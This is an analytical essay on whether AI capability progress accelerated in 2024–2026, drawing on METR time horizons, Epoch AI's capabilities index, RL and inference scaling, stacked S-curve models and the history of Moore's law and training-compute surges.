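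Errors in the human timings are unlikely to have produced the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and the trend looks slower than it is.

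Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for an acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and judged each by how well it predicted new models. They fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

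For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so progress may have settled at a new constant rate or may still be speeding up. None of the eight curves could speed up and later slow down, so the comparison can't show whether the faster pace was temporary.

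WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have focused on in RL. It also has only about a year of results before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. Progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

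Epoch AI repeated the comparison for the ECI with data up to September 2026 and found that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. In September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

But reasoning models don't account for all of the change. The record for non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 10 points in less than eleven months, to GPT-4.5, a rate of about 11 points a year. Each score is uncertain by several points, but this pattern suggests that progress paused after GPT-4 and that part of the acceleration was a recovery from the pause. A pause would also explain why a line with a single bend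 puts the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

### What the growth accounting would require

Cutting the doubling time from 207 days to 89 multiplies the horizon's continuous growth rate by 2.3. Under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, growth in R&D compute would have had to rise from 4.17x a year to about 28x. OpenAI's total computing power grew only about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025.

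Better algorithms could make up the difference only if they improved extremely fast. With an elasticity of 0.454 and training compute growing 4.17x a year, an 89-day doubling time requires algorithmic efficiency to grow about 125x a year. Even a four-month doubling time requires 23x a year, slightly more than the highest of the central estimates from released models. A more likely explanation is that the formula leaves out changes in how developers use compute. It treats training compute as a single quantity, but in 2024 developers began to use much more of it for RL, and they also let models use more compute at inference.

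### How RL could grow faster than the budget

Josh You's *How far can reasoning models scale* (Epoch AI, 2025) examines how long RL compute could keep growing faster than total training compute. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1 and released it four months later. The paper concludes that the tenfold figure almost certainly refers to RL compute alone, because an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute already solved about 25% of the problems on a difficult mathematics competition, which a model with so little total training compute could hardly have done.

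OpenAI has not published how much compute o1 used for RL, so You relied on similar models. DeepSeek's R1, which matched o1 on many benchmarks, used about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for RL, which cost roughly $1 million. This compute was about 20% of the amount used to pre-train its base model, and less than a hundredth of the amount used in the largest training runs of the time. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for RL, less than 1% of its pre-training compute. But its developers had first trained it on reasoning examples written by other models, so it is a weaker guide to how much RL compute a leading developer needed.

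If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a year. Starting from R1's level, it would catch up with a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in about eleven months, even if the largest runs were growing 4x a year. You expected growth in RL compute to slow at that point to the growth rate of total training compute, perhaps within a year of the article, and thought capability growth might slow too.

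A tenfold increase in RL compute adds little to total training compute when RL is a small part of training. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) gives an example in which RL grows from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute and total training compute rises by only about 9%. The table extends the example to show how long a budget growing 4x a year would take to cover each step.

| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase in total | Time needed at 4x a year |
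|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09x | under a month |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8x | 5 months |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5x | 15 months |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2x | 19 months |

Ord thinks xAI reached equal shares of compute for RL and pre-training with Grok 4 in July 2025, because a chart at the model's launch showed similar amounts for each. In October 2025, he believed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but had not reached it.

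### Why a temporary surge leaves a lasting lead

Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years and then returns to doubling every seven months. During those two years it doubles about 6.9 times instead of 3.4, which makes it about eleven times as long as it would have been. That ratio then stays constant because the accelerated path and the original grow at the same rate. On a logarithmic chart, the accelerated path then runs parallel to the original, two years ahead of it.

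The next table starts from a five-minute horizon and follows it for five years.

| Path | Number of doublings | Horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doublings throughout | 8.6 | 32 hours |
| 3.5-month doublings for two years, then seven | 12.0 | 340 hours |
| 3.5-month doublings throughout | 17.1 | 12,000 hours |

For the first two years, the temporary and permanent surges are identical, so a good fit to that period can't distinguish them. After five years, they differ by a factor of 35. A forecaster who extends the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 therefore assumes that RL could keep outgrowing the budget or that some other improvement would take over.

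### Ord's argument that inference did most of the work

RL improves a model's answers at a given length and also teaches the model to use much longer chains of reasoning productively. These longer chains require more inference compute.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate these effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He assumed that Anthropic had built this model from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each benchmark, he drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different output lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it. This gap is the gain from RL at equal output length. He attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

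On MATH Level 5, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points with output length held equal, and longer reasoning added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on OTIS Mock AIME, a math competition test. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gains to each effect, but the reasoning model wrote answers about twice as long as the older model's even with its hidden reasoning switched off. Ord adjusts for this difference.

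The evidence covers only one pair of models and three benchmarks, and Anthropic has not confirmed that one model was the base for the other. If 3.7 started from a better base, Ord's method attributes too much of the gain to RL and too little to inference. The results don't show what happens between later generations of reasoning models, because those differ in many ways besides RL and reasoning length. But they suggest that some of the acceleration came from inference compute, which measures of training compute don't include.

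This changes who pays for progress. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but an answer that takes thirty times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) costs about thirty times as much. In a later discussion, Ord gave the example of a subscriber who pays about $1 a day. If each answer used a thousand times as much inference, the same usage would cost about $1,000 a day unless efficiency improved.

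### How well RL scales

Ord also estimated how much developers gain from more RL. In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. The training curve for o3 supports this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

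A tenfold increase in RL therefore improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference. Comparisons between finished models fit this rule: o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 about three times as many to match GPT-5. Earlier research suggests that a 100-fold increase in pre-training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, improves performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Ord combines these two relationships to estimate that an equally large step would take a millionfold increase in RL. He thinks developers had already scaled up RL by about that much by October 2025, at no more than twice the earlier training cost. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million.

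These exchange rates allow a rough check of whether RL could have caused the acceleration. Let *P* be pre-training compute and *R* be RL compute. If capability rises with the logarithm of each, its rate of improvement from compute is

$$a\,g_P + b\,g_R$$

Here *a* and *b* are the returns to pre-training and RL. Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in *R* has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in *P*, so *b* is one third of *a*. If pre-training grows 4x a year throughout and RL goes from no growth to 1,000x a year, the contribution from compute becomes 2.7 times as large. If better methods initially supply a little under half of all progress and keep their pace, total progress runs 1.9 times as fast, which is very close to the acceleration in the ECI.

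Once RL compute growth also slows to 4x a year, total progress falls to about 1.2 times its original pace. An ECI that rose 8 points a year before the surge would then rise 9 or 10 points a year, instead of 15. It would stay above 8 because RL adds to progress as long as it keeps growing. The calculation depends on Ord's rough exchange rate and assumes that pre-training compute grows 4x a year, though it probably grew more slowly for most leading models after GPT-4. Even so, if the surge explanation is right, progress should slow noticeably once RL takes up a large share of training.

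### Replies to Ord

One reply is that the next thousandfold increase in RL should help at least as much as the last one did. The last one raised capability largely by making longer reasoning useful, and further RL could extend this to still longer reasoning. Ord's own evidence supports much of this, since it shows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means that every tenfold increase brings the same gain. He and his critics disagree more about the cost of the gain than about its size.

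If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, a thousandfold increase takes one year. But if RL already uses as much compute as pre-training and the total budget grows 4x a year, the next thousandfold increase takes about four and a half years. So the reply can be right about the benefit of more RL and still imply a slowdown, as the person making it accepted.

Critics also question whether higher inference costs will deter users. A model that can complete a week-long project is worth much more than one that can complete an hour's work, so a company might pay a hundred times as much for it. Ord agrees that this may hold for some industrial uses, such as programming, but doubts that most consumers would pay even thirty times as much. If companies bring in most of the revenue, inference could keep growing for some time. Cheaper chips and more efficient models would also let developers lengthen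 reasoning without raising prices.

### The rival reading

The acceleration could also mean that capability depends less on total compute than earlier trends suggested. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report large gains during 2025, including a rise from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields. They say the gains came largely from techniques other than larger training runs. They infer that developers have more such techniques to discover and that capabilities are more likely to keep improving than to level off.

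On this view, RL made models more efficient as well as more capable, because a developer could gain a year of progress with only 10% more training compute. If developers keep finding methods like this, a slowdown in compute growth would matter less than it does in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

The low cost of RL is strong evidence that models can improve without larger total budgets, but weaker evidence that compute was unimportant. R1's RL was cheap partly because DeepSeek applied it to a base model that had already used about five times as much compute in pre-training. You also points out that the cost of the final run leaves out parallel experiments to find suitable problems and training methods, which could cost far more. And if Ord is right about inference, some of the cost of progress moved from the developer's training budget to its customers.

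Under both readings, a new method produced a large gain from a small amount of compute. Under the surge explanation, this was a one-time benefit of starting from a low base, whereas under the rival reading developers are likely to find other low bases to start from. The surge is only one case, so it can't show whether they will.

### How the predictions for 2026 fared

You's analysis implied that RL's extra growth might end by the middle of 2026. Other forecasters expected time horizons to return to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026 or during 2027. Ord expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing" from 2027. He thought developers could still increase RL about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and about tenfold again using the compute they already had.

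The ECI shows no slowdown in the first half of 2026. The record rose from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. That is well above the 9 or 10 points a year that the calculation gives if RL no longer outgrows the budget. By 1 September, no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Fable 5, and the record was almost 3 points below the trend line. This could be the start of a slowdown or an ordinary gap between major releases.

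Later scores fit the ordinary gap better. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's scores, puts the record at 174 in late 2026. Epoch AI's September trend line reaches 168 by 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. If GPT-5 still has its fixed score of 150, the record has risen by at least 18 points a year since August 2025. The comparison with the September trend is approximate, because Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 and the September data gave it 126. The timing of releases may also have raised the latest figure, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

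METR's time horizons were of little help until its new suite appeared in November. Newsroom America reports that METR found some capabilities still improving exponentially in its update. This is evidence against a plateau on tasks that a computer can check, but it does not by itself rule out a slowdown, since growth is exponential whether the doubling time is four months or seven.

The apparent acceleration also depends on the success rate used to measure it. In the spring of 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14 hours but an 80% horizon of only about one hour, a factor of 14 compared with four to six for earlier models. Its 50% horizon was slightly above the faster trend, while its 80% horizon was on that trend or slightly below it. Reliability may therefore have improved less than the headline doubling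 time suggests, although 80% horizons are harder to estimate.

### A second acceleration at Anthropic

Todd also asked whether Claude Mythos Preview marked another acceleration. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, which probably gives more weight to programming and long tasks, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's version were roughly on trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and might be about five times as large. A developer couldn't repeat an increase of that size every few months.

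Both explanations became less likely when METR's review found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, apparently not because compute grew faster. According to Infobae, METR estimated that AI tools used in research caused about 80% of the acceleration, but considered that share very uncertain. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no change in pace afterwards. The data from unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

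Epoch AI's scores show a similar change in Anthropic's public models. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by about 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5, 1.7 times as fast. But Sonnet 4.5 was about 5 points below the trend for the best reasoning models, and Fable 5 was slightly above it, so much of Anthropic's extra speed on this index came from catching up with other developers. Catching up may also partly explain METR's result, and METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

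If AI tools did speed up Anthropic's research, progress from RL might have faded in 2026, as You and Ord predicted, while faster research made up for it and kept the ECI on nearly the same line. In that case You and Ord would be right about RL, but predictions of slower overall progress would still have failed. To separate the two effects, developers would have to publish how much compute they used for RL in each model generation.

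Progress in everyday work may have been slower than any of these measures suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines data on OpenAI staff's use of AI for real research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and staff may have given newer models harder or less well-defined work. The slower growth is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that the acceleration may be strongest where computers can check the answers, which is also where RL works best.

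Ord's main forecast concerns 2027 and later, so the record to date can't refute it. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data to Anthropic's progress over the following twelve months, but said it was not confident in that conclusion.

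## Why successive methods can add up to a straight line

If the gains from RL fade, AI progress can keep its pace as long as another method takes over in time. Computer hardware has a long history of such handovers. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on the cost of reading DNA, describes two hardware trends as sums of many S-curves: Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a given area of chip about every two years, and Kryder's law, the doubling of hard drive storage density roughly every year. Each technique behind these trends eventually levelled off, but the totals grew roughly exponentially for decades.

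### The arithmetic of stacked S-curves

Suppose a new method arrives every Δ years, and each one eventually adds *h* to the logarithm of the time horizon. If every method follows the same logistic curve, the log horizon is

$$y(t)=\sum_i \frac{h}{1+e^{-(t-i\Delta)/s}}$$

Here *i* numbers the methods, *i*Δ is the date when method *i* has delivered half its gain (its midpoint), and *s* sets how gradually the gain arrives. A method takes 4.4*s* years to go from 10% to 90% of its gain. After Δ years, each method has reached the point where its predecessor was at the start of that period, so the sum has grown by exactly one step, *h*, and its average slope is *h*/Δ.

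Between steps, the slope rises and falls around this average. Once the steps overlap, the size of the swing as a fraction of the average is about 2*a*/sinh(*a*), where *a* = 2π²*s*/Δ, and it shrinks very quickly as the overlap grows. In the table, a new method arrives every two years and multiplies the horizon by 10.8, which gives an average doubling time of seven months.

| Time each method takes to go from 10% to 90% of its gain | Fastest doubling time | Slowest doubling time | Largest deviation from the straight line |
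|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.2 months | 33 months | factor of 1.44 |
| 2 years | 5.8 months | 8.7 months | factor of 1.08 |
| 3 years | 6.8 months | 7.2 months | factor of 1.01 |

The ripples nearly vanish once each method takes longer to mature than the gap between methods. In the middle row, the horizon stays within about 8% of the line, and METR's estimates are far too imprecise to show ripples of that size. A smooth trend is therefore compatible with progress through a series of separate methods, but it isn't evidence that progress happened that way.

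If one method arrives a year late and the rest follow at two-year intervals, the trend returns to its earlier slope but stays a year behind, leaving horizons shorter by a factor of 3.3 than they would have been. If every gap lengthens to three years, the doubling time rises to 10.5 months. If the gaps stay at two years but each method brings half as many doublings, the doubling time rises to 14 months.

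Suppose instead that each method takes two years to mature, as in the middle row, and that no further method arrives. One year after the last method's midpoint, the doubling time has risen to 17 months, but the horizon is only 21% below the old trend. A year later, the horizon is a factor of 3.4 below the trend and has almost stopped growing. The early part of the slowdown would therefore not show up in measurements as imprecise as METR's.

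### Moving effort between inputs

A trend can also stay fairly smooth without new methods, because developers can move money and compute to whichever input currently adds the most capability. Suppose the first unit of spending on pre-training adds 10 points of capability, the first on RL adds 8, and the first on inference adds 7. Each further unit spent on the same input adds one point less than the last. A developer with two units to spend each year would divide them as follows.

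| Year | Best use of the two units | Gain | Gain from pre-training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both on pre-training | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | Pre-training and RL | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | Pre-training and RL | 14 | 11 |
| 4 | Pre-training and inference | 13 | 7 |
| 5 | RL and inference | 12 | 3 |

The return on every input falls, but the total falls much more slowly than the return on pre-training alone. In general, if *f* is the gain from each input, the developer does best by spreading its spending until the last dollar earns the same everywhere:

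$$f_P'(P)=f_R'(R)=f_I'(I)$$

*P*, *R* and *I* are spending on pre-training, RL and inference. The developer starts using a new input when its return matches that of the old one, so the total shows no sudden bend at that point.

Reallocation delays diminishing returns but doesn't remove them. The developer would have to spend more than three units, instead of two, to gain 19 points again in the fifth year. The line therefore stays straight only if the budget grows or new inputs are added.

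AI developers seem to have done something similar. After GPT-4, pre-training compute grew slowly for most leading models, while RL and inference compute grew quickly. But moving a steady budget among familiar inputs can't speed up progress, and the ECI's growth rate nearly doubled in 2024. This suggests that training models to reason was a new method as well as a new use for compute.

Chip makers also kept the number of transistors on a chip growing through more than one kind of improvement. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, examined chips made by Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013. In the later of two periods, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 33 months, but chips also got larger, doubling in area every 8.3 years. Together, these rates imply that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 25 months,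 which is what Burg and Ausubel measured. The number per chip alone does not show how much slower miniaturisation was.

### S-curves in the history of chips

Burg and Ausubel credit the idea of linked S-curves to Richard Foster and Clayton Christensen, two writers on business and innovation. Foster plotted a technology's performance against the effort companies had put into it, rather than time. Christensen found that some disk drive manufacturers kept improving an old type of recording head long after competitors had replaced it. The point at which a method levels off therefore depends partly on how long companies keep working on it, as well as on physical limits.

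Burg and Ausubel found six waves in the density of Intel's chips. In the table, *h*/Δ is the rise in each wave divided by the time since the previous wave, expressed as a doubling time. The table uses 6.95 for the last level because the printed 9.95 is far outside the paper's interval of 6.9 to 7.0.

| Midpoint of wave | Level reached (log₁₀ transistors per mm²) | Rise since previous wave | Years since previous midpoint | Implied doubling time |
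|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1.26 | | | |
| 1972 | 2.54 | 1.28 | 6 | 17 months |
| 1980 | 3.45 | 0.91 | 8 | 32 months |
| 1991 | 4.49 | 1.04 | 11 | 38 months |
| 1999 | 5.83 | 1.34 | 8 | 22 months |
| 2008 | 6.95 | 1.12 | 9 | 29 months |

Density typically rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for three years or more. These steps averaged a 14-fold increase every 8.4 years, or a doubling every 27 months. They were fairly similar in height, but their timing varied enough that the doubling time more than doubled between the early 1970s and 1991.

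The number of waves is less certain than the table suggests. Burg and Ausubel also fitted two long waves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008. Both the two-wave and six-wave fits beat a pair of exponentials on a score that penalises extra parameters. The six-wave fit scored best, but the method for locating its waves searched for a fast rise followed by several flat years, which favours finding pauses. The data cover only Intel's densest product each year, so some pauses may reflect the company's product schedule.

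Burg and Ausubel link the waves to particular inventions, often with a "perhaps". They tentatively match the sixth wave to a way of printing circuits with deep-ultraviolet lasers. Researchers demonstrated it in 1982, but manufacturers didn't adopt it commercially until the 1990s, so an observer in 1982 would have had to guess when it would matter. According to eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?*, Burg and Ausubel expect density to level off after one or two more waves.

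### How well long-run trends hold up

Other researchers have tested whether exponential trends last, without trying to separate the methods behind them. Koh and Magee, among others, found roughly exponential improvement in many technologies outside computing, usually at slower rates. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested how well such trends predict costs. For each of 53 technologies, they took the average yearly change over five years, projected it up to 20 years ahead, and compared the result with the actual cost, making 6,391 forecasts in all. Costs fell by about 2% a year for milk, 10% for solar panels and 39% for transistors.

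Farmer and Lafond describe the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

In the random walk model, the log cost changes each year by an average amount, μ, plus a random shock, *n*. The next year's change starts from the new cost, so costs don't return to the old line. A late method has the same lasting effect in the stacked model. On average, the random walk predicted costs better than a fixed trend line. But because the shocks accumulate, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is five to seven times that of a one-year forecast.

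This is fairly good evidence that improvement tends to continue. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or severely enough to make the forecasts useless. Beyond about eleven years, technologies improved slightly more slowly than predicted, though few of the data series were long enough to test this.

But the sample leaves out failures. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive over the period. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. The forecasts therefore show how steady progress is in technologies that improve, but they are little evidence of how often a promising technology stops improving.

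### Paying for the next method

New methods may arrive at regular intervals because companies spend more and more to find them. Suppose each method takes *q* times as much research effort as the last, and effort grows at a continuous rate *g*. The time between methods is then

$$\Delta=\frac{\ln q}{g}$$

The slope of the trend becomes *hg*/ln *q*, which is proportional to the growth of research effort. With effort growing 4.17x a year and methods arriving every two years, each method must take about 17 times as much effort as the one before. If growth in effort fell to about 2x a year, the gaps between methods would lengthen to four years and a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues predict the same proportional slowdown, even though each step here is a separate discovery.

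The slowdown would be smaller if new methods came mostly from luck or from research that AI companies don't fund. But evidence from chips suggests that discoveries do get more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over about 45 years, the research effort needed doubled roughly every eleven years.

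Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of their work, counts about 25 doublings of density since the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise in research is about four doublings, so density doubled about six times for each doubling of research. In the ideas equation from the growth accounting, this would put λ/β at about 6, compared with the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues use for AI. The comparison is loose because the two values measure progress in different things, but chips seem to have needed much less research growth to stay on trend than AI algorithms do.

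If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, the equation also implies that a constant number of researchers would have raised density roughly 3,500-fold over the same period, instead of 33-million-fold. Growth would have slowed sharply rather than keeping up with Moore's law.

The commenter objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. The latest doubling added millions of times as much density as the first, so it unsurprisingly took more people. This is a reasonable objection to the word "harder", but it strengthens the case that a straight line on a logarithmic scale depends on rising effort.

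Chip companies also deliberately increased their effort to stay on the line. The Computer History Museum quotes former Intel chief executive Craig Barrett calling Moore's law "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into". Mollick (2006) describes how the law became a self-fulfilling prophecy. When companies treat a trend as a target and spend whatever it takes to meet it, its past steadiness shows that they could afford the spending, but not that progress would have continued without that spending.

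Data from other technologies can't easily separate time from effort. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes research from 1936 by Theodore Wright, who found that aircraft became cheaper to build as workers gained experience and got better tools. In Wright's law, cost falls as a power of cumulative production. If production grows exponentially at rate *g*, then

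$$\text{cost}\propto Q^{-w}\propto e^{-wgt}$$

where *Q* is cumulative production and *w* is the strength of learning. Cost then falls exponentially with time too, just as a generalised Moore's law predicts. The two laws disagree only when production growth changes.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law made the best forecasts, though Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with Moore's. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that both laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, which makes them hard to tell apart. Researchers trying to separate compute from time in AI progress face the same difficulty. Farmer and Lafond also cite some evidence on the other side, from work by Funk and Magee that found fast improvement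 before production grew much.

### Fitting S-curves to AI

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply the S-curve argument to METR's data. They model the time horizon as the product of two logistic curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. In their fit to 15 record-setting models up to November 2025, the base curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its midpoint in June 2026. They conclude that progress will level off unless developers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

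They also prove that multiplying a fixed number of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints gives exponential growth at first, then slower and slower growth, and finally a plateau. In their theorem, all the methods grow from the start, and total growth slows each time a method passes its midpoint. The plateau follows from the assumption that no new methods appear, so the theorem is not evidence for that assumption.

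The fit is also weak evidence. Ge and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve that passed its midpoint in June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in minutes, so the few most recent models dominate the result, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present their model as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

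Later results contradict the single curve. Its midpoint falls in mid-2025, when the best horizon was around two hours. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, which implies a ceiling near four hours, but by the spring of 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 14 hours. The two-part curve is harder to judge because it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when METR's suite could no longer measure the longest horizons. But the ECI was still rising in November, which counts against an early plateau.

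The choice of scale can also hide a pause between methods. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes, near the start of a range where tasks that take humans longer are barely harder for AI. Small gains in capability could therefore have greatly lengthened the next models' horizons. Pre-training may have been levelling off when the ECI stalled after GPT-4, even though the time horizon kept rising.

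Whether the line stays straight depends partly on methods that developers haven't yet scaled up, and outsiders have a poor record of identifying these in advance. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged *MIT Technology Review*'s picks of breakthrough technologies to be poor forecasts.

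## Investment surges that steepened earlier technology trends

Extra spending can also make a trend steeper for a while. From 2012 to 2018, the compute used in the largest AI training runs doubled about every three and a half months, compared with about every two years before. This was largely because developers used many more chips in each run. Since then, compute has doubled about every six months. Progress in supercomputers and computer chips also changed pace, and these cases give some evidence of what happens to a technology when an unusually fast rise in spending ends.

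### What extra spending buys

The simplest use of extra money is to buy more of the same equipment. Total performance is then spending multiplied by price-performance. Suppose price-performance improves 1.4x a year and a buyer doubles its spending every year for four years. Performance grows 2.8x a year during the surge and 1.4x a year once spending levels off. Performance stays 16 times higher than it would have been without the surge, but only while the buyer keeps spending at the new level.

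Extra spending can also bring research forward. A company that hires more researchers may find in four years what would otherwise have taken eight, and a later budget cut doesn't undo those discoveries. If the surge used up a limited stock of promising ideas, progress then runs below its old rate until the technology is back on its original trend. If researchers can instead continue at their old pace, the technology stays ahead of that trend.

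Manufacturers also learn to cut costs as they produce more, a pattern described by Wright's law. Suppose a factory has built ten machines, one a year, and each doubling of its cumulative production cuts the cost per machine by 20%. If its annual output then doubles every year for four years and stays at 16 machines, the cost per machine falls by 36% during the surge, 26% over the next four years and 14% over the four after that. Without the surge, it would have fallen by 10% in the first four years. Costs therefore keep falling after output stops growing, but more slowly.

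Higher spending can steepen a performance trend by buying more equipment, funding research, and giving factories practice. Only the gains from buying more equipment have to end as soon as spending stops growing. A performance trend alone can't separate the three effects, because a large order for chips contributes to all of them. Records of how many machines buyers used are more informative, and some exist for AI.

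### AI training compute after 2012

The best-known estimate of the surge is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis also called "AI and Compute". It runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which used about 300,000 times as much compute. The fitted doubling time for compute was 3.4 months, or about tenfold growth a year. OpenAI later added systems from 1959 to 2012 and found that compute had doubled about every two years in that period, close to Moore's law.

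OpenAI attributes the change mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. In its worked examples, AlexNet trained on two chips for five or six days, while a later project, Neural Architecture Search, used 800 chips for 28 days and about 5,400 times as much compute. On a log scale, using 400 times as many chips accounts for roughly 70% of that increase, running them about five times as long for 19%, and using chips that were 2.7 times as fast for 11%. Other pairs of systems would give different shares.

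This growth required technical advances as well as money, because some of the extra spending was possible only once researchers had learned how to use larger machines. According to OpenAI, most projects before 2014 used no more than eight chips because few researchers had the infrastructure to train on many at once. From 2014 to 2016, most used 10 to 100 chips, and adding more brought diminishing returns. New training methods then made it practical to use more.

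*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) separates growth in spending from the fall in hardware costs. Compute for the largest training run rose tenfold in a little under a year, while the cost per operation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run must therefore have risen about six- to ninefold a year. (Carey gives a slightly slower rate because of a formula error.) On these figures, spending accounts for 76% to 92% of the growth in compute.

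### Revising the 3.4 months

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found slower growth than OpenAI's original fit, using data on 123 notable systems instead of 15. They estimated that compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022.

The two datasets agree well over the years they share. For systems from September 2012 to December 2017, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 6.2. Most of the difference between the headline doubling times comes from adding the years after 2017, when growth was slower.

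Sevilla and colleagues prefer to explain the data with two trends. Compute for ordinary systems doubled every five to six months both before and after 2016. In late 2015, a few companies began much larger projects, starting with AlphaGo, which used about a hundred times as much compute as the ordinary trend predicted. Compute for these large projects then doubled only about every ten months. A single line fitted from 2012 to 2017 is too steep because the large projects cluster near the end of that period.

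On this reading, the surge was mostly a one-time jump in what companies would pay for a single project. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that a sharp change in funding caused it, but they first chose the large systems by eye and say they aren't confident in the distinction between those systems and the rest.

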